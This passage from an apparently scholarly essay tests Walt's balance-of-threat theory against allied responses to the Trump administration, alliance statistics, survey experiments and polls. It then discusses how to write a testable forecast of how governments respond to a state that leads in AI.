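An analyst who is free to rescore intent and redefine balancing can always avoid a result that counts against the theory. Layne's article broadens the definition of balancing further. Besides soft balancing, he discusses "economic prebalancing", in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first and arms later, and "leash-slipping", in which a state builds up its forces so it can act independently, although it does not fear attack. Leash-slipping may well be common, but Walt can't count it as support for his theory because it is a response to power without a threat.

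Suppose a researcher uses the wider definition and lists five acts that count as soft balancing, such as refusing the use of a base or organising a hostile vote. Suppose also that an ally that feels no threat has a 30% chance of doing each one in a given year for ordinary reasons, independently of the others. If any one act is enough, the researcher will find "balancing" by that ally with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If fear raises the chance of each act to 50%, the probability rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The researcher is then only about 1.16 times as likely to find soft balancing when the ally is afraid as when it is not, so the finding is very weak evidence of fear.

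Researchers can measure soft balancing by counting the acts and comparing the total with that of a normal year. With 20 allies and five possible acts each, they should expect about 30 acts in an ordinary year and 50 in a year when the allies feel threatened. Chance would typically change these totals by only four or five acts if the allies acted independently, but governments copy one another, so the real evidence would be weaker. For France in 2003, the comparison would have to include 1966, when it left NATO's military command, and 1986, when it refused to let American bombers fly over its territory on their way to Libya. Neither Pape nor Paul showed that 2003 was unusual compared with that record.

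Walt's *Taming American Power* (2005) defines soft balancing more narrowly, as states deliberately coordinating their diplomacy to get a result that Washington opposes and that they could not get separately. The Franco-German-Russian effort at the United Nations probably qualifies. Later events don't suggest that it was the start of anything larger, since seven more countries joined NATO in 2004 and France returned to the alliance's military command in 2009. Pape could reply that American policy became more cautious, so his condition for military balancing no longer held.

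Iraq therefore gives Walt modest support at best. His stronger evidence from these years is that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran resisted American power more actively than France or Japan did. Walt argues that they did so because they had more to fear from Washington. All six countries faced the same superpower, so its total strength cannot explain the difference. The countries' own ambitions might, and a researcher would need to measure those separately.

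### What Walt predicted in January 2026

Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, brought a larger change in American conduct than the Iraq war had, because he threatened allies. On 20 January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries caught between great powers should combine instead of competing for favour. Walt's article on the return of balance-of-power theory appeared in *Foreign Policy* three days later.

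Despite his title, Walt attributes any balancing to American conduct. He writes that if former friends are starting to balance, the cause is "entirely" the administration's short-sightedness and the president's predatory impulses. His evidence includes Trump's claims on Canada, Greenland and Panama, the use of tariffs to force concessions, and threats of force against Denmark. He does not argue that the United States had become stronger. It had become weaker relative to China since 2000, which on Waltz's theory should have given other countries less reason to act against it. If the allies really were balancing, that supports Walt's theory over the one in his title.

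The article is thin as a forecast. Most of it describes things that had already happened, and the summary in Harvard's record of it is that "nobody should be surprised" by the world's reaction. Walt predicts that the United States will keep losing partners unless the administration abandons its "predatory playbook" and shows that it will work with others for the common good. He sets no date and does not say how much distancing would count as balancing.

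His other statements from those weeks are more useful because they rule things out. In *The Predatory Hegemon* he writes that the United States is "not about to face a vast countervailing coalition". He also told the columnist Andreas Kluth that he did not see NATO, without the United States, allying with China, as Kluth reports in *At Davos, the world rebalanced against a bully*. Either event would prove him wrong. But Waltz's followers would hardly expect Europe to join a Chinese alliance either, now that China is a peer, so if he is right, that would not favour his theory over theirs. He does expect a backlash but, like Waltz, gives no date for it: "Maybe not today, maybe not tomorrow".

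Kluth also asked whether Walt was surprised that allies had spent a year flattering Trump. "Not really", Walt answered, because resistance would hurt the countries that tried it and many would have to act together. Both obstacles are real, but he could use them to explain a delay of any length unless he says which governments should overcome them first. The European Union should have been among the first to resist, since it negotiates trade as a single body, yet in July 2025 it accepted what Walt calls a one-sided deal.

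His better explanation is that European leaders hoped the deal would keep Trump behind Ukraine, which suggests that they feared Russia more. More generally, he expects weaker states to put up with a predatory protector if they face a worse threat or depend heavily on its market. The part about threats can be tested, because governments near Russia or China should give in more than governments far from both. Canada became one of the most outspoken critics, which fits that part because distance protects it well. But it also sent about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so its criticism does not fit the part about market dependence.

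The evidence on perceived intent is unusually good. In December 2025, before Davos, Danish military intelligence published an assessment that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". This is a threatened government's own judgement. Although Danish officials knew the public would read it, it is better evidence than historians of the Arab alliances have from Riyadh in 1955.

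### What the allies did

Other countries mostly accommodated the United States at first. Japan and South Korea promised large investments in exchange for lower tariffs. Australia and Ukraine offered access to critical minerals. In August 2025, a White House spokesperson presented such deals as proof that the policy was working, and for most of that year she had a reasonable case.

Diversification became more visible later. Carney set a goal of doubling Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, signed a trade agreement with Indonesia, and in January 2026 announced a "strategic partnership" in Beijing. The European Union signed agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. Lawfare reports that Trump's threats helped Canada's Liberals overcome a 25-point deficit to win the 2025 election, and that Canadians boycotted American goods.

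Almost every item on the list has a second explanation:

| What governments did | As a response to an American threat | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU trade agreements | Less exposure to American pressure | Tariffs make other markets more attractive; the Mercosur talks were decades old |
| Canada's partnership with China | A counterweight to a neighbour that talks of annexation | Repair of a costly quarrel that dated from 2018 |
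| NATO's 2025 pledge to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035 | Preparation to manage without Washington | Fear of Russia; Trump had demanded it |
| The Saudi-Pakistani defence pact of September 2025 | Insurance against American pressure | Israel had bombed Qatar, another American partner, a week earlier |

Tariffs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. An exporter that faces a new tariff looks for other customers whether or not its government fears for its territory. Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% but made no claim on Indian land, and India's response looks much like Canada's. Narendra Modi went to a summit in Tianjin, China, soon afterwards and later agreed with Vladimir Putin on a target of $100 billion in trade by 2030. So tariffs alone may explain the trade response, and any extra effect of the threats to annex territory would have to show up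 in defence.

Defence budgets are poor evidence for this, because allies who obey Washington and allies who fear it will both spend more. Joshua Kurlantzick's *Trump's Defense Demands Are Pushing Asian Allies Toward China* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes the administration pressing Asian partners for large increases, as it had pressed NATO. Where the money goes is better evidence. An ally that thinks the United States might attack or coerce it should avoid weapons that need American parts and software. Denmark, which had the most reason to worry, chose a Franco-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025, but announced in October that it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters. In January 2026 several European allies sent small contingents to Greenland. That was probably the closest any of them came to military balancing, although they described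 it as preparation for an Arctic exercise.

American unreliability may explain much of this better than an American threat does. The political scientist Robert Kelly (2025) predicted that allies would hedge and drift because they could no longer count on American commitments. Walt combines the two explanations when he writes of an "unreliable and potentially hostile America", but they imply different behaviour. A country that doubts its protector will defend it should arm against its old enemies and look for other protectors, while a country that fears its protector should try to reduce the protector's influence over it and may befriend those enemies. European rearmament against Russia fits the first pattern, and Canada's approach to Beijing fits the second somewhat better.

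By September 2026, the Trump administration was at times putting relations with Russia and China ahead of its own allies, according to Drezner (2026) in *So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?* Morten Andersen, a Norwegian scholar quoted in The New Republic's *Donald Trump Has Lit a Global Match*, expects this kind of "great power collusion" instead of a return to balancing. If he is right, US allies in Europe and Asia have fewer potential partners, and their failure to form a coalition would be weak evidence of how much they fear the United States.

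By the spring of 2026, Walt had moved from forecasting to advice. In *The United States Has Become a Rogue State*, published on 26 March, Walt (2026) set out what the rest of the world could do about American conduct. If governments act on that advice, their behavior is somewhat weaker evidence for balance-of-threat theory, which is meant to predict what they would do without it.

The next American president, who takes office in January 2029, could provide a cleaner test by dropping the territorial claims and threats while American power stays about the same. Walt expects trust to be hard to rebuild, but on his theory new efforts to escape American influence should slow within a few years. Kelly expects them to continue, because allies would know that the following election could reverse the policy again.

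## Statistics, experiments and opinion surveys: measuring threat before the response

A change of American president can test the theory only if someone records how hostile the United States looks to each government before that government responds. Historians and forecasters have mostly done this in words. Statisticians, experimenters and pollsters use numbers, which are harder to adjust later but may not measure quite what Walt meant by perceived intent.

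### Threat in the alliance data

Statistical studies of alliances usually start from a list of every state in every year, including years in which no alliance formed. The researcher scores the threat to each state by a fixed rule, then checks whether states with high scores sign more alliances. Unlike Walt's list of alliances, this method counts a threatened state that signs no alliance as evidence against the theory. Because the rule is fixed, the researcher also can't adjust it to fit a single case.

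Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021) report in *Threats at Home and Abroad* that researchers have had difficulty consistently finding a link between threat and alliance, even though the link seems obvious. Jesse Johnson had earlier studied outside threats alone in *External Threat and Alliance Formation* (2017). The 2021 article argues that many of the dangers leaders face come from inside the country, and that leaders seek a different kind of treaty for those dangers. The table gives its results for alliances formed between 1946 and 2009.

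| Kind of pact | What the partners promise | What encourages it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | To fight if the other is attacked | Threats from other states |
| Consultation | To confer in a crisis | Threats that make civil war more likely |
| Neutrality or non-aggression | To stay out of the other's wars, or not to attack each other | Internal threats most likely to draw in other countries |

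The result for defence pacts supports Walt's theory, and a researcher who counted all treaties together could easily have missed it. The last row fits the theory less well. A government may well sign a non-aggression pact with the state it fears, as Mozambique did in 1984 with South Africa, which was backing the rebels Mozambique was fighting. That is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing, but in a count of treaties it looks like one more alliance formed under threat. So a finding that threatened states sign more treaties doesn't show that they balance, unless the data also record whom each treaty was with and whom it was against.

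What goes into the threat score also matters. Researchers often take the state's neighbours and the great powers, drop those that seem friendly, and add up the military and industrial capabilities of the rest. Intent counts only in the decision to drop friendly states, which in effect fixes the weights in advance by multiplying each country's power by 1 if it looks hostile and by 0 if it doesn't. Repeating the analysis with every country included would show whether intent improves the predictions, which is what Walt and Waltz disagree about. The result would depend heavily on how the researcher decides which states seem friendly.

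### Proxies for intent

Many studies have used alliances themselves for this, on the reasoning that countries with similar allies probably have similar interests. One standard measure, known as S, gives each state a score for its commitment to every state in the system, from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact. For two states with commitments aᵢ and bᵢ to each state i, in a system of N states,

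S = 1 − 2 × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / 3N.

S runs from −1 to 1, and each state counts as its own ally. Suppose there are ten states, and A and C have no allies. Their commitments differ only towards A and C themselves, by 3 in each case. The differences total 6, so S is 1 − 2 × 6/30, or 0.6. If A then signs defence pacts with B and D, the total rises to 12 and S falls to 0.2. A researcher who treats any state with a score below 0.4 as a potential enemy would now count C as a threat to A, even though C has done nothing.

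The error is worse if A joins C. A defence pact between the two makes their commitments identical, and S rises to 1. Even if A signed only out of fear, C is now coded as entirely friendly, and the data no longer show a clear case of bandwagoning. This is the same mistake as lowering a state's intent score after another state joins it, except that here a formula lowers the score.

As a precaution, researchers usually use the previous year's score. That helps with a state's first alliance, but alliances can last for decades, so the previous year's score often reflects a choice the state made long before. France's score for the Soviet Union in 1955 depended heavily on France having joined NATO in 1949. A researcher could avoid this problem by always using the score from a date before either state had any relevant allies, but that score would become more out of date with each year studied.

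Using past military disputes as a proxy avoids the circularity, since a researcher can count threats and uses of force without looking at treaties. But a state may have few past disputes because its enemies deterred it, or because its aims have only recently changed. In late 2025 either proxy would have scored the United States as harmless to Denmark, because the two were allies with no recent military dispute. Danish military intelligence did not consider the United States harmless, and Walt's theory is about the threats that states perceive.

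Lists of rivalries come closer to measuring what leaders believe. William Thompson and David Dreyer's *Handbook of Interstate Rivalry*, for example, identifies pairs of states whose leaders regarded each other as competitors and threatening enemies. But such lists have to rely on diplomatic histories written by people who knew which alliances followed. Blind coding of archives would address this problem, but it would be slow work for two centuries of world politics.

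A poor proxy also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose frightened states form an alliance in 6% of years and other states in 2%, and that a proxy puts states in the right group three times out of four. If half of all states are frightened, the group that the proxy labels as threatened will form alliances in 5% of years and the other group in 3%, which halves the difference. With 500 observations in each group, the expected result is 25 alliances against 15, a gap that chance could produce fairly easily. A perfect measure would give 30 against 10. The mixed statistical record is therefore weak evidence against Walt's theory, and by the same reasoning it can't be much evidence for it.

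### Changing one thing at a time

Experimenters don't need a proxy, because they decide what participants learn about a country and then ask how threatening it seems. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States that compared the realist view that threat comes from unequal power with the constructivist view that a shared identity reduces it. The results supported both views. Participants perceived more threat when their own side was militarily weak and less when they shared an identity with the other side. A shared identity also made them more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

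In two of the three experiments, the effect of power depended on identity. This result helps show whether Walt's sources of threat should be added or multiplied. If they are added, a shared identity should lower threat by the same amount whether the other side is strong or weak, but if they are multiplied, it should lower threat more when the other side is strong. The two experiments therefore count against simple addition, but they are a weak basis for choosing a formula because the third did not show the same pattern.

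Identity is also not quite the same as intent. People may feel less threatened by a country like their own because they expect it to behave well, which Walt would accept, or just because they like it. Later versions of the design use similarity of values, which is a little closer to something a coder could look up. *The Perception of Threat* (Savickas 2013), a master's thesis, followed a Spanish-German study in using it and applied it to Hungary.

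In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) ran experiments within opinion polls in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about an unnamed country that was close to developing nuclear weapons, randomly described as a democracy or not, and said whether they would support attacking it. They were substantially less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy. The description changed how threatening the country seemed and how wrong it seemed to attack it, but had little effect on expectations of cost or failure.

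The comparison is useful for balance-of-threat theory because the two countries were otherwise identical. They had the same bomb programme but frightened people to different degrees, so perceived threat can change while capability stays the same. Waltz could accept this as a fact about voters and still doubt that it matters for alliances. Legro and Moravcsik could add that regime type is a cause from liberal theory.

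*Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks 2025) describes the standard design, in which respondents give their opinion on a strike before answering any questions about their reasons. Someone who has just opposed a strike may then play down the threat to sound consistent, which would be after-the-fact coding by the respondent. Because regime type was randomly assigned, its effect is secure, but the claim that lower fear caused the lower support is less secure. Asking a random half of the sample about the threat first would show how much the order matters.

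### What else a description conveys

Respondents may also infer details from the word "democracy" that the experimenter left out. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate but Unequal* (2025), argued that Americans take it as a hint that the population is white, and that race explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. In one of their experiments, a third of respondents were told only the country's regime type, and the rest were also told whether its people were white.

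Tomz and Weeks replied that the data do not support this. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one, and they were still reluctant to attack democracies when they knew the country's racial makeup. Tomz and Weeks also went back to an earlier survey in which people had written down what they imagined the country was like. Two researchers coded the answers without knowing which description each person had read, and found no mention of skin colour. Even counting words such as "Iranian" or "Western", fewer than one answer in 20 on average referred to race or ethnicity. The historical studies lacked this kind of blind coding, which is much easier in a survey because the respondents aren't famous people whom coders would recognise.

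Race probably does not explain the result, but the method for checking applies to any hidden assumption. Tomz and Weeks divide the effect of the word "democracy" into αβ, the part that works through the assumption, and γ, everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that "democracy" lowers support for a strike by 12 percentage points. Suppose also that it leads an extra 20% of respondents to assume the country is an American ally, and that this assumption lowers support by 15 points. Then αβ is 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, and γ is 9. An experiment on perceived intent would need to separate out the effects of assumptions about power, distance and weapons in the same way, or simply tell respondents about all three.

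### Power changes how people read intent

*The Damocles Delusion*, a newer study, combines capability with beliefs about intent and finds the opposite effect of power from the earlier study. In survey experiments in China and the United States, respondents imagined leading either a powerful or a weaker country. Those leading the powerful country saw a neighbour that was acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening. The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition.

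Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero had found that weakness made people more afraid. The two results may be compatible if weakness makes people fear a stronger rival and a feeling of strength makes them quicker to trust their existing suspicions. The Chinese survey gives some support to the second idea, because prior beliefs about aggressive intentions had a larger effect on respondents imagining a powerful country.

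If that holds outside surveys, it would help fill in the weights Walt left out, because it suggests that stronger governments put more weight on intent when they judge a threat. A researcher could check this against diplomatic files. The evidence so far is thin, though, because the experimenters randomly assigned only power and relied on the beliefs about intent that respondents already held.

These studies do not show that governments form alliances accordingly. They measure fear, support for a military strike and willingness to cooperate on economic policy, and the respondents do not have to find a partner, pass a budget or live with the result. Becker, DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *External Threats and Support for International Security Cooperation*, come closer with a survey experiment on whether Japanese voters accept security commitments more readily when threats increase. They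 say that little is known about this, which is striking given how much of the field assumes it.

An experiment could test the choice of ally directly by asking respondents which of two neighbours their country should ally against, with the neighbours differing at random on all four of Walt's sources of threat. If hostile intent raised a neighbour's chance of being the target by 24 points and superior power raised it by 12, intent would have twice the weight of power, at least for those respondents and descriptions. The researcher could then publish the weights and apply them to real alliances. Former diplomats would be better respondents than students, and it would be worth checking whether the two groups give similar weights.

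### Who people name as a threat

Opinion polls measure views of real countries on known dates. For Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* (2025), interviewers asked people in 25 countries from January to April 2025 to name their country's most important ally and greatest threat. The questions were open-ended. Among the 24 countries surveyed other than the United States, the United States was the most common choice of ally in 12 and tied for first in three more. It was the most common choice of threat in six and tied for first in two. Europeans often named Russia as the greatest threat, and people in Asia and the Pacific tended to name China.

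In Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Kenya, the United States ranked first both as an ally and as a threat. The Hill's *Majorities in Canada view US as top threat, top ally* (2025) reports that 55% of Canadians named it as the top ally and 59% as the top threat, so at least 14% must have given both answers. In Mexico the figures were 37% and 68%. The two answers can be consistent, because a country that buys most of your exports and guards your airspace can both help and harm you more than any other.

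The raw percentages are poor measures of perceived intent. Respondents could name a country as the "greatest threat" for any of the reasons in Walt's theory, including power and proximity, or because of trade. When Pew Research Center asked Americans who had named China what kind of threat they meant, 97% said it threatened the economy at least a fair amount and 94% said the same of national security. Among those who named Russia, 71% saw an economic threat and 98% a security threat. Kenyans or Argentines who named the United States may have been thinking of economic harm rather than invasion.

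Changes over time are more informative, because distance stays the same and power changes slowly. Pew's 2019 survey used slightly different wording, asking which "country or group" would be the greatest threat to people's own country in the future. According to ThePrint's *Canadians who see US as threat tripled since 2019, finds Pew survey* (2025), the share of Canadians naming the United States had tripled, which puts it at about 20% in 2019. Over that period it was mainly US conduct that changed, so the rise of nearly 40 points is reasonable evidence of a change in perceived intent. The usual difficulty applies, because Trump was threatening Canada with both annexation and tariffs.

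In other countries, the share of people naming the United States rose relative to the share naming China, but the cause is unclear. In Indonesia, more people named China than the United States in 2019, but the order had reversed by 2025, according to a separate analysis of views of China (Pew Research Center, 2025). In South Africa, the two had been roughly level, and the United States was now far ahead. Since each person could name only one greatest threat, an Indonesian who had named China could become more worried about the United States and name it instead, without fearing China any less.

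The available figures for 2026 measure favourability, which is a vaguer idea. Re: Russia (2025) reports the 2023 and 2025 figures in the table, which are international medians from Pew. The 2026 figures cover 20 countries and come from James Griffiths's *Globe and Mail* report, *China now viewed more favourably than U.S. in 20 countries* (2026).

| Favourable view of | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
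| United States | 59% | 49% | 36% |
| China | 31% | 36% | 46% |

The gap has gone from 28 points in America's favour to 10 points in China's, though the exact size of the change is uncertain because the countries surveyed may not be the same each year. This gap doesn't measure fear. People can dislike a government that they don't expect to harm them, and Canadians could name the same country as both their best ally and their worst threat in one interview.

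### Could polls stand in for governments?

The 2025 survey did measure threat before the response. Interviewers finished months before Carney announced a partnership with China, and nobody can now change the answers. A forecaster who used only the levels of perceived threat would have expected Mexico to resist Washington even more than Canada did. But in December 2025 Mexico's Congress voted for tariffs of up to 50% on goods from China and several other Asian countries, which was much closer to what Washington wanted. Either the Mexican government was less alarmed than the Mexican public, or it was just as alarmed and could not risk showing it. We can't tell which from the poll, and only the second explanation fits Walt's theory, under his conditions for bandwagoning.

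Public fear can push a democratic government into acting, as the Canadian election of 2025 suggests. But politicians who have already decided to move away from a powerful country have reason to talk up the danger, and a poll taken during their campaign would then measure an effect of that decision, even if the policy was not yet official. So a poll that predates a policy's announcement is not enough to show that fear led to the policy. Comparing the answers with private government assessments from the same months would help, once archives open. Until then, they could be compared with published assessments like Denmark's.

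Coverage is another problem. Pew's 25 countries did not include Denmark, whose government had unusually good reason to fear the United States by the end of the year. Pew also left out China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, where people may not tell an interviewer what they think, or their opinions may have little effect on the government. Even if all 24 countries other than the United States had comparable figures for two dates, a correlation below about 0.4 between rising fear and later resistance could easily be due to chance.

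Polls would be more useful if they asked better questions. Pollsters can already ask about one kind of danger at a time, as the surveys in Pew Research Center's *German Views of the U.S.-Germany Relationship Turn Sharply Negative* (2025) show. In September 2025 Germans viewed relations with Washington much more negatively than they had a year before, but when asked separately about security, they saw Russia, and not China, as a major threat. To test Walt's theory, pollsters would also need to ask people to rate each major power separately, first on how much military harm it could do to their country and then on how likely it is to try. With economic harm added, the same two questions could also be used to survey officials and to ask about a state that leads in AI.

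With those ratings, a poll could serve as a dated measure of perceived intent in democracies, more useful for tracking changes than levels. The existing series is too sparse for that, because the comparable threat questions date from 2019 and early 2025, before the crisis over Greenland. If a new American president drops the territorial claims in 2029, researchers will need answers from 2028 to show how much people feared the United States before the change.

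## What would a testable forecast about an AI leader look like?

The United States is also the current AI leader, the state whose companies or agencies hold the most capable AI. A record of how hostile it looks to other governments would therefore help predict how they will respond to its lead. Analysts have published many predictions about a state that pulls ahead in AI, but most depend on something other than perceived intent, and few come with a stated result that would prove them wrong.

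### What analysts expect

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest prediction, that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals might start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres, missile strikes and finally wider war. The prediction depends on the leader's capability, because rivals have reason to act whatever they think the leader wants. If the leader loses control of a very powerful AI, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. This is close to Waltz's reasoning, except that rivals respond with sabotage instead of alliances.

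The prediction that rivals will sabotage a bid for AI dominance seems hard to falsify. An act of sabotage would confirm it, and if nobody bids for dominance, Hendrycks and colleagues can say that the threat of sabotage worked. They also point out that some cyberattacks would leave few signs, because training runs are hard to predict even without tampering, so outsiders might never learn that sabotage had occurred. The prediction would fail if a state openly pursued dominance, its rivals knew, and the project finished undisturbed. To test this, researchers would have to define a bid for dominance in advance. The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues mention also give the prediction little support. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Nobody carried out either attack,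 and both the Soviet Union and China became nuclear powers.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect a race for a decisive military advantage to risk war, but they say rivals might hold back if they don't understand what is at stake, if the project stays secret, or if they think they can still win. The last condition makes the prediction easier to test, because a rival close behind should be less inclined to attack than one far behind.

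Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have shown that states can race without any hostility. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. Countries are more likely to hurry when they think the advantage of coming first outweighs the added risk.

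In a simplified version, coming first is worth 10 (A) and coming second is worth 4 (B). At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of coming first, and a country that hurries alone comes first 80% of the time. If the country that comes first built its AGI in a hurry, both countries lose 2. If neither hurries, each can expect 7. A country that hurries alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 2, or 7.2, so it hurries. Its rival can then expect 3.6 from staying slow and 5 from hurrying too, so both hurry and each can expect 5 instead of 7.

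Perceived intent could still matter in this model, through the value of coming second. Countries can race without being hostile, but enough trust could stop them. Abraham and colleagues use B to reflect what a country gains by adopting the other's AGI, and a government's estimate of that gain surely depends on how it expects the leader to behave. If each country trusts the other enough to put B at 9, a country gets 8.2 by hurrying alone and 9.5 if neither hurries. Even if its rival hurries, it does slightly better by staying slow (7.6) than by hurrying too (7.5).

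*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China but reaches a worse outcome. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike increases the danger. Adding shared risks, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, can make cooperation possible.

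Power transition theory holds that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI because AI changes the economic, demographic and political capacities that the theory treats as the sources of power. The argument is conceptual, so a forecaster would have to add dates and thresholds. But the theory does imply that a leader should face less danger of war when it is far ahead than when its challengers have nearly caught up, which is roughly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

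The widest range of predictions is in a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, each stress a different variable:

| Author | Main claim | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah Kreps | The danger is greatest in a long, unclear period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer | Uncertainty |
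| Miles Brundage | Fast competition leads companies and states to neglect safety and security | Speed |
| James Fearon | AGI will not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power | Nuclear deterrence |
| Karl Mueller | Fear of a disarming attack could cause a preventive war even if such an attack is impossible | Leaders' beliefs about capability |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | States and companies could enforce standards that set military AI apart from civilian AI | Whether outsiders can tell the two apart |

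Mueller comes closest to Walt, since both care about what leaders believe, but Mueller focuses on beliefs about what AI can do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise traces the danger to an expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give perceived intent a much larger role. They argue that a rival has most reason to attack if it believes that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Doubt about any of these lowers the risk, so Washington could make itself safer by showing restraint. If they are right, credible reassurance should make sabotage less likely even when the American lead stays the same,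 whereas it should make no difference if only capability matters.

### Two attempts to use Walt's theory

None of these predictions comes from balance-of-threat theory itself. Two articles do apply the theory to technology, and both treat China as the threat.

In *The US Way or Huawei*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) studied how 70 governments treated Huawei, the Chinese company then competing to build 5G mobile networks around the world. They used a four-point scale to code each government's position as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen governments were using Huawei without apparent restrictions, six had banned it completely, and the other 46 were in between.

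Christie and colleagues hypothesise that a state that feels threatened by China will become more likely either to reject Huawei or to accept it. Either result could count in the theory's favour, so only finding no relationship would count against it. They also left out perceived intent, which they call "virtually impossible to operationalize".

That left the size of each country's economy, its military spending and its distance from Beijing. China's own power is the same for all 70 governments, so the first two variables measure how well each government can resist China more than how much China threatens it. Larger and better-armed countries were more likely to reject Huawei, which fits Walt's expectation that very weak states bandwagon. Distance made no detectable difference. Reliance on the United States was a better predictor. In the model, a country with the fewest American troops had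 a 44% chance of using Huawei freely, compared with 5% for a country with the most. Christie and colleagues conclude that governments mostly followed the country that protects them. Some of those governments accepted American troops because they feared a neighbour, so this result may hide part of the effect of threat, and it isn't evidence about perceived intent.

Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, did include intent. They measured China's power by its publications, patents and market shares in AI and related technologies, its offensive capability by its policy of joining civilian and military research, and its aggressive intentions by cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. They dropped proximity because digital threats cross borders easily. They sorted Western responses into three grades of balancing, from diplomatic coordination to bans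 and export controls to partnerships that exclude China, and found that the responses fitted balance-of-threat theory.

The article is a self-described "plausibility probe", a step before a proper test, and is reasonable as one. But the theory could hardly have failed, because the evidence on threat and balancing comes from the same years, 2017 to 2023, agreeing to an American request counts as balancing, and there is no second state for comparison. The same measures would probably make the United States look threatening too, since it has powerful AI companies, military AI and its own spies. European governments sided with it anyway, presumably because they trusted it more than China, but a count of China's cyberattacks does not measure that trust.

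The two articles also classify Ethiopia in opposite ways. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a telecoms auction there in May 2021, in which Vodafone, with American government finance, outbid a company that Huawei supported. They call this balancing against China. Christie and colleagues list Ethiopia among the countries that were using Huawei freely that October. Both may be right about the facts, because a government can sell a licence to the highest bidder and still welcome Huawei's equipment. But a forecaster could have claimed success whether they had predicted that Ethiopia would balance against China or that it wouldn't.

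### Writing the forecast

A forecaster could avoid these problems by publishing every choice before the governments respond. The first entry would name the leader and a date, for example the United States on 31 December 2026, and give the evidence for its lead. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the groups of processors that train and run AI models, while China had 15%. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. The forecast should also say what happens if China overtakes the United States before the deadline. The simplest rule is to void the forecast.

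The forecast should use a rule to select the responding states, as Christie and colleagues did when they took the top third of the world's economies. It would be best to leave China out, because almost every theory expects it to compete with the United States, so its behaviour would not distinguish between the theories.

Each government's view of China still matters, because Walt expects states to balance against the greater threat. Japan, for instance, could become more suspicious of the United States and still side with it against China. The forecaster therefore has to score both powers from each government's point of view:

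- **Aggregate power.** Computing power is a convenient measure, but it favours the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) asks instead which capabilities a state controls at each layer of AI, and reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Segal notes that China trains nearly half of the world's top researchers.
- **Proximity.** Physical distance is what Walt meant. A forecaster might add dependence on the leader's chips, cloud services and models, because a state at the centre of a network can cut others off or watch what they do. But dependence also makes resistance expensive, so the forecast has to say which effect it expects to be stronger.
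- **Offensive capability.** This would cover the harm that the leader's military and cyber forces could do to each state. If Fearon is right, the score should be lower for states with secure nuclear weapons.
- **Perceived intent.** The best evidence would be blind-coded government assessments from before the date, and polls that ask how likely the leader is to use its AI to harm the country.

The forecaster then has to fix the weights, and should publish a second forecast without intent for comparison.

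Deciding what counts as a response is at least as hard. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing control with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries. A government could adopt most of these out of fear or simply because they made commercial sense. The table gives one possible set of rules.

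| What a government does about the leader's AI | How to code it |
| --- | --- |
| Bans the leader's chips, models or cloud services from its armed forces or infrastructure, citing a danger from the leader | Balancing |
| Signs an agreement to build military or frontier AI with other states, excluding the leader for security reasons | Balancing |
| Organises diplomatic opposition to the leader's AI policies | Soft balancing, with a separate score |
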